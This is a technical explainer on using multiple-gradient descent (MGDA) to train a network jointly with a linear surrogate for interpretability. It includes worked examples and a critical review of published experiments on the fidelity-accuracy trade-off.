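Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly calculating the gradient of the error, which points in the direction that raises the error fastest, and moving the parameters slightly the opposite way. A network with two errors has two gradients, and a step that lowers one error can raise the other. MGDA, which Charalampakos and colleagues use for joint training, combines the gradients into a direction that lowers both errors. Désidéri (2012) proved in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* that MGDA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no direction slopes downwards for both errors. Sener and Koltun adapted the algorithm to large networks.

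### The shortest vector between two gradients

Let a be the gradient of the prediction loss and b the gradient of the fidelity gap. MGDA steps against a weighted average of the two:

d = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If we draw a and b as arrows from the same point, the tip of d slides along the straight line between their tips as w goes from 0 to 1. MGDA picks the w that makes d shortest. The squared length of d is a quadratic function of w:

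|d|² = |b|² − 2w × b·(b − a) + w² × |a − b|²

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The slope of this function is zero at

w = b·(b − a) / |a − b|²

If the result is below 0, MGDA uses 0, and if it is above 1, MGDA uses 1.

Suppose a is (4, 0) and b is (−1, 1). Then b − a is (−5, 1), so w is 6/26, or about 0.23. For a small step against d, each error falls at a rate given by the dot product of its gradient with d.

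| Method | w | d | Rate at which the loss falls | Rate at which the gap falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 6/26 | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Equal weights | 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 (it rises) |

Equal weights lower the loss about ten times faster but raise the gap. Any w between 1/5 and 1/3 would lower both errors here, though that range changes with the gradients during training.

The two rates in the first row are equal because d, at its shortest, is perpendicular to the line between the tips of a and b. Otherwise, sliding the tip of d along the line would shorten it. So a·d and b·d are equal, and since d is a weighted average of a and b, both products equal d·d, the squared length of d. This is positive unless d is zero, so both errors fall.

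Sometimes the shortest vector is at one end of the line. If a is (4, 0) and b is (1, 1), the formula gives a negative w, so MGDA sets w to 0 and steps against b alone. The gap then falls at a rate of 2 and the loss at a rate of 4. In general, the error with zero weight falls at least as fast as the other.

*Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) derives the same direction as MGDA from a different goal, which is to maximise the smaller of the two improvements for a given step length. MGDA therefore gives priority to whichever error is improving least.

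### One round of joint training

Each round of joint training moves the surrogate one step towards a better fit, then the network one step. For the network's step, the algorithm calculates a and b, finds w, and moves the parameters against d by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

We can work through one round by hand for candidate A, the original house-price network, if we pretend that its only parameters are its four prices and that each can vary freely. In tens of thousands of dollars, the network's prices are 21, 31, 35 and 53, the true prices are 22, 30, 37 and 55, and the formula's prices are 20, 30, 40 and 50. The formula is already the best fit, so its step changes nothing. With four houses, each entry of a is the network's price minus the true price, divided by two, so a is (−0.5, 0.5, −1, −1). Using the formula's prices in place of the true prices gives b, which is (0.5,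 0.5, −2.5, 1.5).

The weight on the loss is then 8/9.5, or 0.84. With a learning rate of 0.1, the price of house 3 rises from $350,000 to about $351,200. The loss and the gap each fall by 0.22, the loss from 2.5 to 2.28 and the gap from 9 to 8.78.

If the agency keeps taking very small steps and refits the formula each time, w stays between 0 and 1 and the two errors keep falling by equal amounts. Training stops at a loss of 0.07 and a gap of 6.57. The loss has almost disappeared, but the gap is only about a quarter smaller than at the start. A weighted sum with equal weights would end with both errors at 2.01, whatever prices it started from. MGDA's result depends on the start because the gap begins 6.5 larger than the loss and the difference stays the same throughout training.

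### Where the steps end

The published algorithm is supposed to repeat until the network is locally Pareto-optimal. A program cannot check this directly, but it can test for Pareto stationarity by checking whether d is close to zero. The network passes this test if even one objective's gradient is zero.

Every MGDA step lowers both errors, so MGDA never trades accuracy for fidelity. If ordinary training has already brought a network to a minimum of the prediction loss, a is zero and MGDA leaves the network unchanged, even if its surrogate fits badly. (Candidate A could move only because four free prices can still get closer to the true ones.) Joint training with MGDA reduces accuracy indirectly, by stopping before the prediction loss has fallen as far as it could.

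The gap's gradient can also be zero, and this is a more serious problem. It is

b = (2/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) × ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ

If the network's outputs equal the surrogate's, every difference in this sum is zero, and so is b. The formula for w then gives 0, so d is also zero. The surrogate needs no correction either, so neither model changes. Any network that matches its surrogate exactly is therefore Pareto-stationary, however badly it predicts.

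The network that prices every house at $0, our earlier example of weak Pareto optimality, is such a case. Raising every price in both models would improve it, but MGDA misses this improvement because it gives the loss no weight.

A weighted sum would not stop there, since any positive weight on the loss produces a step towards higher prices. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves a related general result, that MGDA can stop wherever a plain sum of the errors can, and in other places too. The paper also reports an experiment in which networks were trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces, with the gradient of the plain sum measured as a sign of how much further the sum could fall. Late in training, this gradient was largest under MGDA and one other specialised method, and both had higher training losses than training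 on the plain sum.

Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, train models for accuracy and for a sensible ranking of input features, using a different rule to combine the gradients. Their method stops early if either gradient is negligible, because they take this to mean that the corresponding objective is near its optimum. It would stop at the $0 network, whose gap is at its optimum.

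### Small gradients make small steps

A network is unlikely to match its surrogate exactly, but a near match also slows descent. MGDA's d is the shortest vector on the line between a and b, so it is never longer than either. Suppose that a is still (4, 0) but b has shrunk to (−0.01, 0.01). The weight on the loss drops from 0.23 to 0.0025, and both errors fall about 6,000 times more slowly than before, even though the loss is just as steep.

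Joint training also limits how far the loss can fall. With small steps, the loss never falls faster than the gap unless w is zero. The gap cannot go below zero, so across all rounds with a positive w, the loss can fall by no more than the gap at the start of training. It can fall further only if a step that considers the gap alone happens to reduce the loss by more than it reduces the gap. A newly created network often gives nearly the same output for every input, which a linear formula can match closely, so joint training may well begin near one of these useless stopping points.

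MGDA therefore gives more weight to the objective with the smaller gradient. If the gradients a and b are perpendicular, with lengths of 4 and 1, the weight on a is 1/17. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) describes MGDA as emphasising the largest gradients, which contradicts the formula.

The balance also depends on the units of the two objectives. Charalampakos and colleagues use cross-entropy as the prediction loss for classification and squared differences for the gap, so an equal decrease in both has no special meaning. Kurin and colleagues note that Sener and Koltun's software rescales the gradients before combining them, using each gradient's length and the current error. This rescaling preserves the guarantee of reaching a Pareto-stationary point, but the joint training algorithm omits it.

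### What Adam changes

The guarantee that both errors fall applies to small steps taken exactly against d. But Charalampakos and colleagues used Adam in their experiments, a version of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. This changes the step's direction as well as its length.

Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same amount, so its direction depends only on the signs of the entries in d. If the loss has gradient (4, 0) and the gap has gradient (−1, 1), Adam replaces d = (0.15, 0.77) with a multiple of (1, 1). The loss still falls, but the gap does not, because the dot product of (1, 1) with the gap's gradient is zero. If the gap's gradient were (−1, 0.9), the gap would rise.

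The experiments therefore test a mixture of MGDA and Adam, to which Désidéri's convergence proof does not apply. This mixture may work better than MGDA alone, because Adam enlarges steps that have been small for a while and so could move a network away from a useless stopping point that plain MGDA would take a very long time to leave. Adam would not help a network that started exactly at such a point, where every gradient is zero. Choosing w to minimise the length of d after Adam's rescaling could restore most of the guarantee, although Adam's averaging of past gradients could still interfere.

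### Noise from small batches

Networks usually train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, because calculating the gradient over the whole dataset at every step is slow. Each minibatch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient. This noise averages out over many steps if the weights on the objectives are fixed, but not with MGDA, because w depends on the noisy gradients.

Suppose a network has one parameter, and the loss has a slope of 2 and the gap a slope of −1. The slopes have opposite signs, so the network is Pareto-stationary and its parameter should not change. But if the gap's slope is −3 on half of the minibatches and 1 on the other half, it still averages −1, and the parameter does change. On the first half, the slopes have opposite signs, so MGDA takes no step. On the second half, both slopes are positive, so MGDA steps against the smaller one, 1. The average step is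 therefore 0.5 instead of 0, and the network drifts in the direction that lowers the loss and raises the true gap.

*Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge with noisy gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) gives a corrected method and proves that it converges, and *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* proves convergence for another extension of MGDA to noisy gradients. The joint algorithm has no such correction. As written, it uses the whole training set in every round, which would avoid the problem, but Charalampakos and colleagues also suggest stochastic gradient descent, which would reintroduce it.

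### Do fixed weights work as well?

MGDA became popular for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several prediction tasks. Sener and Koltun reported in 2018 that no fixed weighting they found in an extensive search came close to it at recognising two overlapping digits. When predicting 40 face attributes, MGDA's average error was 8.25%, compared with 9.62% for equal weights.

Two studies challenged such results in 2022. Kurin and colleagues compared several specialised methods, including MGDA, with the plain sum of the errors, and gave all of them standard protections against overfitting. None of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods had looked better partly because they stop short of the minimum, which reduces overfitting, and that techniques needing less computation can reduce it too. In their biggest test, which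 trained a simulated robot on 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with MGDA.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the fixed weights instead of keeping them equal. They trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese and plotted the errors on the two languages. The specialised methods all gave results on the same front as the fixed weights, and in most runs the weights they set barely changed during training. MGDA also cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at a similar speed and improved the entire front.

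Xin and colleagues also repeated the test on faces, tuning every method carefully. The error was 9.23% with fixed weights and 9.53% with MGDA, reversing the original order. They found that the learning rate and similar settings affected the results far more than the choice of method, so a poorly tuned baseline can easily make a new method look good.

Hu and colleagues, who showed that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions, tested this on three prediction tasks from a robotics dataset. They fitted 100,000 models with random task weights, and the results clustered around solutions that did well on only one or two tasks. MGDA, run on the full dataset until it converged, found more balanced solutions that the weighted sums had missed. However, the models were linear, with a single hidden unit for all three tasks. Hu and colleagues do not endorse any particular algorithm, and they point out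 that a wide enough network can do its best on all tasks at once, so there is no trade-off. This last point doesn't extend to joint training, because even a very large network cannot match both the true prices and a straight line unless the true prices lie on that line.

Gama and Grassi tested harder problems in 2025. Their scores measure how much better or worse a shared network did, on average, than a separate network for each task.

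| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit and redraw another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did badly, but well-chosen fixed weights nearly matched the best specialised method each time, probably because the specialised methods' weights settled to stable values later in training. However, Gama and Grassi took the fixed weights from earlier runs of specialised methods, so finding them still took computation. Some choices also gave unstable results, and one set for the molecules scored anywhere from about −50% to −95%. A fast version of MGDA scored −6.4% on the digits, which was better than equal weights but too low for Gama and Grassi to include it in the later tests. *AutoScale* (2025) also concludes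 that fixed weights often do as well as the alternatives in practice, and that the main difficulty is finding good ones without much computation.

This difficulty is much smaller in joint training, which has only two objectives. Trying nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 takes nine training runs, and each can give the agency a different compromise. MGDA has a clear advantage only if nine runs take too much computation or if the front bulges outwards near the compromise the agency wants. As we saw earlier, the front has no such bulge for a sufficiently flexible network with a linear surrogate and squared errors.

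### Aiming at a chosen compromise

One run of MGDA produces one network, and the user does not choose which compromise it represents. In the earlier example of a network with a single parameter, t, the starting value decides the outcome:

| Starting t | Final t | Final loss | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two runs end at solutions that are only locally Pareto-optimal. The other two reach the true front but stop at its ends, because MGDA halts once it can no longer reduce both errors together. With small steps, it would reach the balanced solution at t = 1.5 only if it started there.

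*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) makes the same criticism and adds that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods. It proposes looking for a direction near the average of the gradients instead of near zero, which suits people who want the best average result. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that methods for finding a single solution usually treat all objectives as equally important. But an agency that has to justify its valuations to customers may care more about the gap than the loss, or the reverse.

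Fouladi and Rahmani let the user choose a number λ between 0 and 1. If the gradients conflict, their method removes from each gradient the part that works against the other objective, then adds the remainders with weights 1 − λ and λ. For the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the remainders are (2, 2), which lowers only the first objective, and (0, 1), which lowers only the second. The two objectives fall at rates of 4 and 0.5 when λ is 0.5, and at rates of 0.8 and 0.9 when λ is 0.9.

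This gives the user some control, but raising λ favours the second objective when the gradients conflict and the first when they agree. Changing λ also affects only the path of descent, since the method, like MGDA, can stop at any Pareto-stationary point it reaches.

Other methods use a user's preferences about the trade-off to target part of the front, or try to cover the whole front efficiently. Hu and colleagues list several of each. Charalampakos and colleagues mention, but do not use, a hypernetwork, which is a second network that takes the user's preferred weights as input and produces the parameters of the first. After training the hypernetwork once, the agency could generate a network for any setting of the weights and compare the results. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library for training models to rank items such as search results, includes 21 multi-task methods, only some of which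 are designed to find the front.

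## What did the joint-training experiments find?

In two studies, researchers at the Athens University of Economics and Business trained a network together with a single linear surrogate for all the data. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos used fixed weights in 2023, and Charalampakos and colleagues used MGDA in 2025. In both studies, a linear surrogate matched the jointly trained networks much more closely than it matched ordinary ones, but the jointly trained networks were usually somewhat less accurate. No other group appears to have repeated either study, and several claims about MGDA do not match the printed results.

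### Fixed weights on five datasets

Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos used five public datasets. In three of them, the network predicts a number: a red wine's quality, the price of housing in a Californian district, or a car's fuel consumption. In the other two, it predicts a yes-or-no outcome: whether an adult has a high income (the Adult dataset) or whether a Titanic passenger survived. The smallest dataset covers 398 cars and the largest covers 48,842 adults.

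For each dataset, they trained a network and its surrogate at nine weights on the prediction loss, from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared these pairs with an ordinary network, whose surrogate they fitted afterwards, and with a linear model trained on the true answers. The results come from five runs and use data kept out of training. These are some of the results for Californian housing:

| Training | Prediction error | Fidelity gap |
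|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.410 | 0 |
| Joint, weight 0.1 | 0.403 | 0.0006 |
| Joint, weight 0.3 | 0.381 | 0.006 |
| Joint, weight 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.025 |
| Joint, weight 0.7 | 0.262 | 0.056 |
| Joint, weight 0.9 | 0.204 | 0.152 |
| Ordinary network | 0.237 | 0.199 |

The sizes of the errors suggest the prices were on a standardised scale. If so, an error of 0.237 means the ordinary network leaves about 24% of the variation in prices unexplained.

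With a weight of 0.1, the gap fell by 99.7%, but the network was barely more accurate than the linear model. With a weight of 0.5, the gap was 87% smaller than after ordinary training, and the network kept about 60% of its lead over the linear model.

The other four datasets show a similar pattern. Each cell for a network gives its prediction result, then its gap.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Joint, weight 0.1 | Joint, weight 0.5 |
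|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (error) | 0.598 | 0.541, 0.034 | 0.569, 0.001 | 0.540, 0.014 |
| Cars (error) | 0.176 | 0.098, 0.093 | 0.153, 0.001 | 0.117, 0.013 |
| Adult (accuracy) | 82.4% | 85.0%, 0.033 | 83.6%, 0.001 | 84.8%, 0.013 |
| Titanic (accuracy) | 77.4% | 78.5%, 0.048 | 76.4%, 0.001 | 77.6%, 0.017 |

Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos write that low weights reduce predictive performance only slightly. This is reasonable for the Adult data, where accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points, although that was more than half of the network's lead over the linear model. It doesn't fit the housing data, where the error rose by 70%, or the car data, where it rose by 56%. On the Titanic data, the network trained with a weight of 0.1 was less accurate than the linear model, though a difference of one point there is only a few passengers.

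On the housing data, the network trained jointly with a weight of 0.9 had a lower error and a smaller gap than the ordinary network, so it dominates the ordinary one. The same happened with at least one weight on the wine and car data, and on Adult a weight of 0.7 gave the same accuracy with a gap of 0.018 instead of 0.033. This is encouraging but odd, because ordinary training minimises only the prediction loss. The surrogate may have reduced overfitting, or the ordinary networks may have stopped training too early. The results include no measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

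On the wine data, joint training unexpectedly widened the gap at some weights. The gap was 0.036, 0.056 and 0.086 at weights of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 0.034 under ordinary training. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos suggest that this is because a linear model predicts wine quality less well than a network does. But that cannot be the whole explanation. If training had minimised the weighted sum, the gap on the training data could not have exceeded that of the ordinary network, since the ordinary network and its surrogate would then have given a lower sum. The surrogate may still have been lagging behind the network when training stopped, which an exact refit would have corrected.

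For Adult, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos also report the surrogate's R², which was 0.57 after ordinary training, 0.73 with a weight of 0.9, 0.83 with 0.5 and 0.97 with 0.1. Between ordinary training and a weight of 0.1, the share of variation left unexplained fell about 14-fold, from 43% to 3%, while the gap fell about 33-fold, from 0.033 to 0.001. Rounding alone cannot explain the difference. The gap is the unexplained share multiplied by the variance of the network's outputs, so the outputs probably became less varied too, which shrinks the gap without making the formula a better match.

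### Local surrogates of the same networks

Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos then tested whether the jointly trained networks were also easier to explain one prediction at a time. They used LIME to build a local surrogate for each test case and compared it with the network at ten nearby points, made by adding random noise to the case. LIME needs a separate fit for every case, so they did this for only one run, and for only 500 cases each on Adult and housing.

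The local gap was smaller than after ordinary training in 38 of the 45 combinations of dataset and weight, but it did not rise or fall steadily as the weight increased. On the Titanic data it was 0.119, 0.009 and 0.153 at weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.131 for the ordinary network. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos attribute this inconsistency to the training objective, which includes no local term. The missing term could explain a weak relationship, but such large swings between neighbouring weights look more like noise from a single run.

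### MGDA on four datasets

In the 2025 experiments, Charalampakos and colleagues kept the linear surrogate but used MGDA to set the weights. They tested this method on the public datasets Adult, Californian housing, Power and Magic, and compared it with ordinary training, equal fixed weights and a new random weight at every step. For classification they report the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

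| Measure | Linear model | Ordinary network | Equal weights | Random weights | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: error | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Power: gap | 0 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.00089 |
| Housing: error | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Housing: gap | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Adult: F₁ | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Adult: gap | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.000012 |
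| Magic: F₁ | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Magic: gap | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |

MGDA had the smallest gap on all four datasets. On housing and Magic, it also predicted better than either of the other joint methods.

The abstract reports improvements of more than 99% in the gap with a loss of less than three percentage points of accuracy, but both parts of this claim hold only on Adult. Compared with ordinary training, the gap fell by more than 99.9% on Adult and Magic, though the F₁ score on Magic also fell by four points. On housing and Power, the gap fell by only about 95%, and accuracy in this sense does not apply because the network predicts a number. Charalampakos and colleagues also write that equal and random weights did worse than MGDA on every metric, but random weights had a slightly higher F₁ score on Adult, and all three methods had the same error on Power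 to two decimal places.

The size of the improvement also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. On housing, that network's gap was 0.31 in 2025 but 0.199 in 2023. On Adult, it was 0.08 in 2025 and 0.033 in 2023. Equal weights gave similar housing results both times, with an error of about 0.30 and a gap of 0.025 or 0.03.

### Was the comparison with fixed weights fair?

On housing, MGDA had both a lower error and a smaller gap than equal weights. It therefore had a lower sum of the two, which is what training with equal weights is meant to minimise. So the equal-weights network must have stopped short of the minimum, reached a poor local minimum, or fitted the training data better than the test data. In any of these cases, better tuning might have narrowed the difference between the methods, as it did when Xin and colleagues compared methods for multi-task learning.

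The results with random weights raise a similar doubt. These weights average one half, so over many steps they should have nearly the same effect as equal weights. But the gap on Power was 0.015 with equal weights and 0.003 with random ones. Since two similar methods can differ fivefold, a difference of that size between MGDA and another method is weak evidence that MGDA is better.

Charalampakos and colleagues also tried nine fixed weights on the housing and Adult datasets. They report that only weights below 0.3 gave gaps like MGDA's, and that these weights made the networks much less accurate. The 2023 results for housing are broadly consistent. A weight of 0.4 gave a gap of 0.015, almost the same as MGDA's 0.014, but an error of 0.340, compared with MGDA's 0.27. If the networks in the two studies were comparable, MGDA found a clearly better compromise.

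Incomplete training of the fixed-weight networks would explain this advantage more simply than an outward bulge in the front, which fixed weights cannot reach. A bulge could not explain why MGDA also achieved a lower equally weighted sum, since fixed weights can reach the point where that sum is lowest.

### Spreads that cannot be right

Some of the plus-or-minus figures given with the averages in the 2025 results cannot be standard deviations. For Adult, the gap under MGDA is 0.000012 ± 0.004. A gap cannot be negative, so a standard deviation of 0.004 would require a few runs with much larger gaps, and those runs would raise the average above 0.000012.

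With n runs, the standard deviation of a quantity that cannot be negative is at most √n times its average, and it reaches that limit only when all but one of the runs give zero. The spread for Adult is about 333 times the average, which would require at least 111,000 runs. Magic's 0.00003 ± 0.001 would require about 1,100, and the 0.003 ± 0.05 for random weights on Power about 280. The figures cannot be standard errors either, because a standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, so it is never larger than the average.

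Either the averages or the spreads must therefore be wrong. If the spreads are misprints, the claims about the gap are unaffected. But if the spread for Adult is correct and there were five runs, as in 2023, the average gap must have been at least 0.0018, or 150 times the printed value. The improvement over ordinary training would then be less than 98%, and no dataset would meet both parts of the abstract's claim. Charalampakos and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction.

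### Local surrogates and images

Charalampakos and colleagues repeated the test with LIME and added MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The network had to distinguish one particular digit from all the others. For the images, they made the ten nearby points by deleting random patches instead of adding noise. They tried both a standard network and a convolutional one, a type designed for images.

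| Dataset | Ordinary network | Equal weights | Random weights | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0021 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00057 |
| Housing | 5.67 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.085 |
| Adult | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.038 |
| Magic | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| MNIST, standard network | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

MGDA had the smallest local gap every time. Its largest improvement, 98.5% on housing, matches the claim in the text, but equal weights achieved 97% on the same data and random weights 98%. Almost all of the benefit on housing therefore came from training the two models together rather than from how the weights were set. On Magic and Adult, only MGDA made much difference.

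The figure of 5.67 for the ordinary housing network is strange, because a local formula only has to fit a small region, yet its gap was 18 times that of a single formula for all the data. The added noise may have created combinations of features that do not occur in real districts, and an ordinary network's outputs can be erratic for such combinations. The measure also seems unstable, since the corresponding figure in 2023 was 1.26 with the same amount of noise.

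Charalampakos and colleagues do not report how well the MNIST networks recognised the chosen digit. They refer readers to the earlier prediction results, which cover only the four tabular datasets. This matters because about nine in ten images do not show the chosen digit, so a network that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time, and a formula could match it perfectly.

### Two alternatives to the joint objective

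Charalampakos and colleagues also tested two variants of their method to see whether the joint objective was necessary. In the first, each model learned only from its own error, so the surrogate imitated the network without influencing it. In the second, they trained an ordinary network, then trained a copy of it together with a surrogate. The copy's objective gave equal weight to the gap and to a combination of the prediction loss and a penalty for departing from the original network's outputs. This variant is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another.

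| Dataset | Separate losses | Distillation | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (error, gap) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.005 | 0.06, 0.00089 |
| Housing (error, gap) | 0.23, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.08 | 0.27, 0.014 |
| Adult (F₁, gap) | 0.78, 0.09 | 0.78, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.000012 |
| Magic (F₁, gap) | 0.86, 0.05 | 0.86, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.00003 |

Both variants had larger gaps than MGDA but predicted better on all four datasets. The paper nevertheless concludes that the variants were worse on both measures.

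With separate losses, the network is trained as an ordinary network, so its gap should be the same as after ordinary training. The two gaps matched, or nearly matched, on housing and Adult. On Magic, the gap was 0.05 with separate losses and 0.11 after ordinary training, even though the two networks predicted equally well. This suggests that the surrogate fitted after ordinary training was not the best one available, and that the ordinary baseline for Magic looks worse than it should. MGDA's gap would still be more than 99.9% smaller than 0.05, if its printed average is correct.

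Distillation appears to offer the best trade-off in either study. It reduced the gap by 64% to 88% compared with ordinary training, with no measurable loss of predictive accuracy. An organisation that cannot accept a loss of accuracy might well prefer it to MGDA.

However, the prediction results for distillation are identical to those for ordinary training on all four datasets, including the spreads, as we would expect if they described the original network rather than the copy. To reduce the housing gap from 0.31 to 0.08, the copy's predictions would typically have had to move by at least 0.27 on the standardised scale, assuming the original surrogate was the best fit. That could have left the average error unchanged, but it would be surprising if both the average and the spread stayed the same on every dataset.

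### Data spread over many devices

Both studies kept all the data in one place. In federated learning, several devices or organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. Each one trains on its own data and sends its updated parameters to a server, which combines them. Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Explainability and Continual Learning meet Federated Learning at the Network Edge*, extended the two-level problem to this setting. Their example is a group of hospitals that want to predict a side effect of treatment, and to explain the predictions, without pooling patient records. If hospital k has prediction loss lossₖ and fidelity gap gapₖ, the problem is:

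minimise both Σ lossₖ(θ) and Σ gapₖ(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the φ that makes Σ gapₖ(θ, φ) smallest

Each hospital's loss and gap are averages over its own patients, and the sums weight every hospital equally. A hospital with 100 patients therefore counts as much as one with 10,000, which would not be true if the hospitals pooled their records.

Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos give no algorithm or experiments for this problem. They expect the main difficulty to be that hospitals have different kinds of patients, so each has its own Pareto front and one pair of models may not suit them all. As one remedy, they suggest that each hospital train its own network and surrogate. Communication is another obstacle. MGDA calculates its weight from the two gradients for all the data combined, so applying it directly would require every hospital to send two gradients in each round instead of one.

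*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) also combines surrogates with federated learning, but its method, xFedAlign, leaves the main model's training unchanged. Each device trains the main model, fits a surrogate to it, and works out which features most influence the surrogate's predictions for each class. It sends a compressed and slightly noisy summary of these to the server, which takes the median of the summaries. Each device then adjusts its surrogate to bring the surrogate's explanations closer to this median.

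In xFedAlign's algorithm, the main model takes steps on its own loss alone, as in the variant with separate losses, and the conference slides by Wasif and colleagues confirm that this is intended. The printed objective, however, would amount to joint training, since it adds the surrogate's error to the main loss and minimises the total over both models. The theorem that xFedAlign converges to a stationary point of this full objective does not fit the algorithm, because the surrogate's error will usually still have a nonzero gradient when the gradient of the main loss is zero.

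If xFedAlign trains the main model as usual, the model's accuracy should match that of ordinary federated learning, apart from random variation. On MNIST, with similar data on eight devices, both scored 98.6%. But on a credit dataset with two classes, xFedAlign scored 73.5% and ordinary federated learning scored 30.0%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. An explanation method that doesn't affect the main model cannot cause this difference, so the training runs must have differed in some other way.

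The main benefit Wasif and colleagues report is that explanations agree better across devices. They measure disagreement as the average divergence between each device's explanation and a shared reference. When the devices had very different mixes of digits, the divergence averaged 0.076 with xFedAlign and 0.110 when each device explained its model independently, although the two methods use different references.

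They call the adjustment towards the median the main cause of this consistency, but in their tests the noise had a larger effect. Disagreement between explanations rose from 0.084 to 0.093 without the adjustment, and to 0.133 without the noise. It also rose, to 0.116, when each surrogate had more time to fit its own model, with four passes over the data at each refit instead of one.

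## How far can the model outperform a close surrogate?

A network can be more accurate than its surrogate only if the two give different answers, so a small fidelity gap limits how much better the network can be. The limit is simplest in terms of root-mean-square errors, the square roots of the mean squared errors used so far:

surrogate's error ≤ √(prediction loss) + √(fidelity gap)

The first term on the right is the network's root-mean-square error, so the network can beat its surrogate by at most √(fidelity gap). If the gap in the house example were 0.01, the network's typical error would be at most $1,000 smaller than the formula's. No straight line has a typical error below $28,400 on the four houses, so the network's typical error would be at least $27,400.

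### Why the limit holds

For each house, the surrogate's error, g − y, is the sum of its difference from the network, g − f, and the network's error, f − y. Squaring this and averaging over the houses gives:

mean of (g − y)² = fidelity gap + prediction loss + 2 × mean of (g − f)(f − y)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last mean is at most √(fidelity gap) × √(prediction loss), so the right-hand side is at most (√(fidelity gap) + √(prediction loss))². Taking square roots gives the limit.

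For the original house-price network, the two terms are $15,800 and $30,000, so the formula's typical error could be as high as $45,800. It is $30,800 because the network's errors partly cancel the formula's departures from it. The error would reach $45,800 only if the network's price lay between the formula's price and the true price, the same fraction of the way along for every house.

*Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) proves a related probabilistic result for models that correct a simpler model's errors. The probability that the surrogate misses the true value by a given amount depends on the sum of two numbers, one measuring the model's inaccuracy and the other the surrogate's infidelity. For local surrogates, *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, 2020) bounds a model's error on new data using a measure of how well the surrogates fit the model.

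A surrogate can appear close to the network and still predict much worse. Eshbaugh found linear surrogates that tracked a network closely but were less accurate than the network, and sometimes than a linear model trained directly on the data. This is consistent with the limit, because a surrogate with a high R² can still differ substantially from the network. The house formula has an R² of 0.93 with respect to the network, yet typically differs from it by $30,000.

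### The best possible trade-off

We can work out the whole Pareto front by hand if the predictor is free to give each house any price. A large enough network has this freedom on its training data. Joint training with fixed weights then minimises w(f − y)² + (1 − w)(f − g)² for each house. For a given surrogate, the slope with respect to f is zero at:

f = w × y + (1 − w) × g

The best predictor is therefore a blend of the true price and the surrogate's price. It differs from the true price by 1 − w times the distance between the two, and from the surrogate's price by w times that distance. If S is the surrogate's own mean squared error against the true prices, then:

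prediction loss = (1 − w)² × S

fidelity gap = w² × S

The weighted sum is w(1 − w) × S, so for any weight w strictly between 0 and 1, the best surrogate is the one with the smallest S. For a linear surrogate, this is the ordinary least-squares line through the true prices, which the agency could have fitted without a network.

For the four houses, this line is candidate E from earlier, and S is 8.05. The line predicts a price of $413,000 for house 3, which sold for $370,000.

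| Weight on the loss | Predictor's price for house 3 | Prediction loss | Fidelity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $412,600 | 7.89 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | $408,700 | 6.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | $391,500 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.9 | $374,300 | 0.08 | 6.52 |

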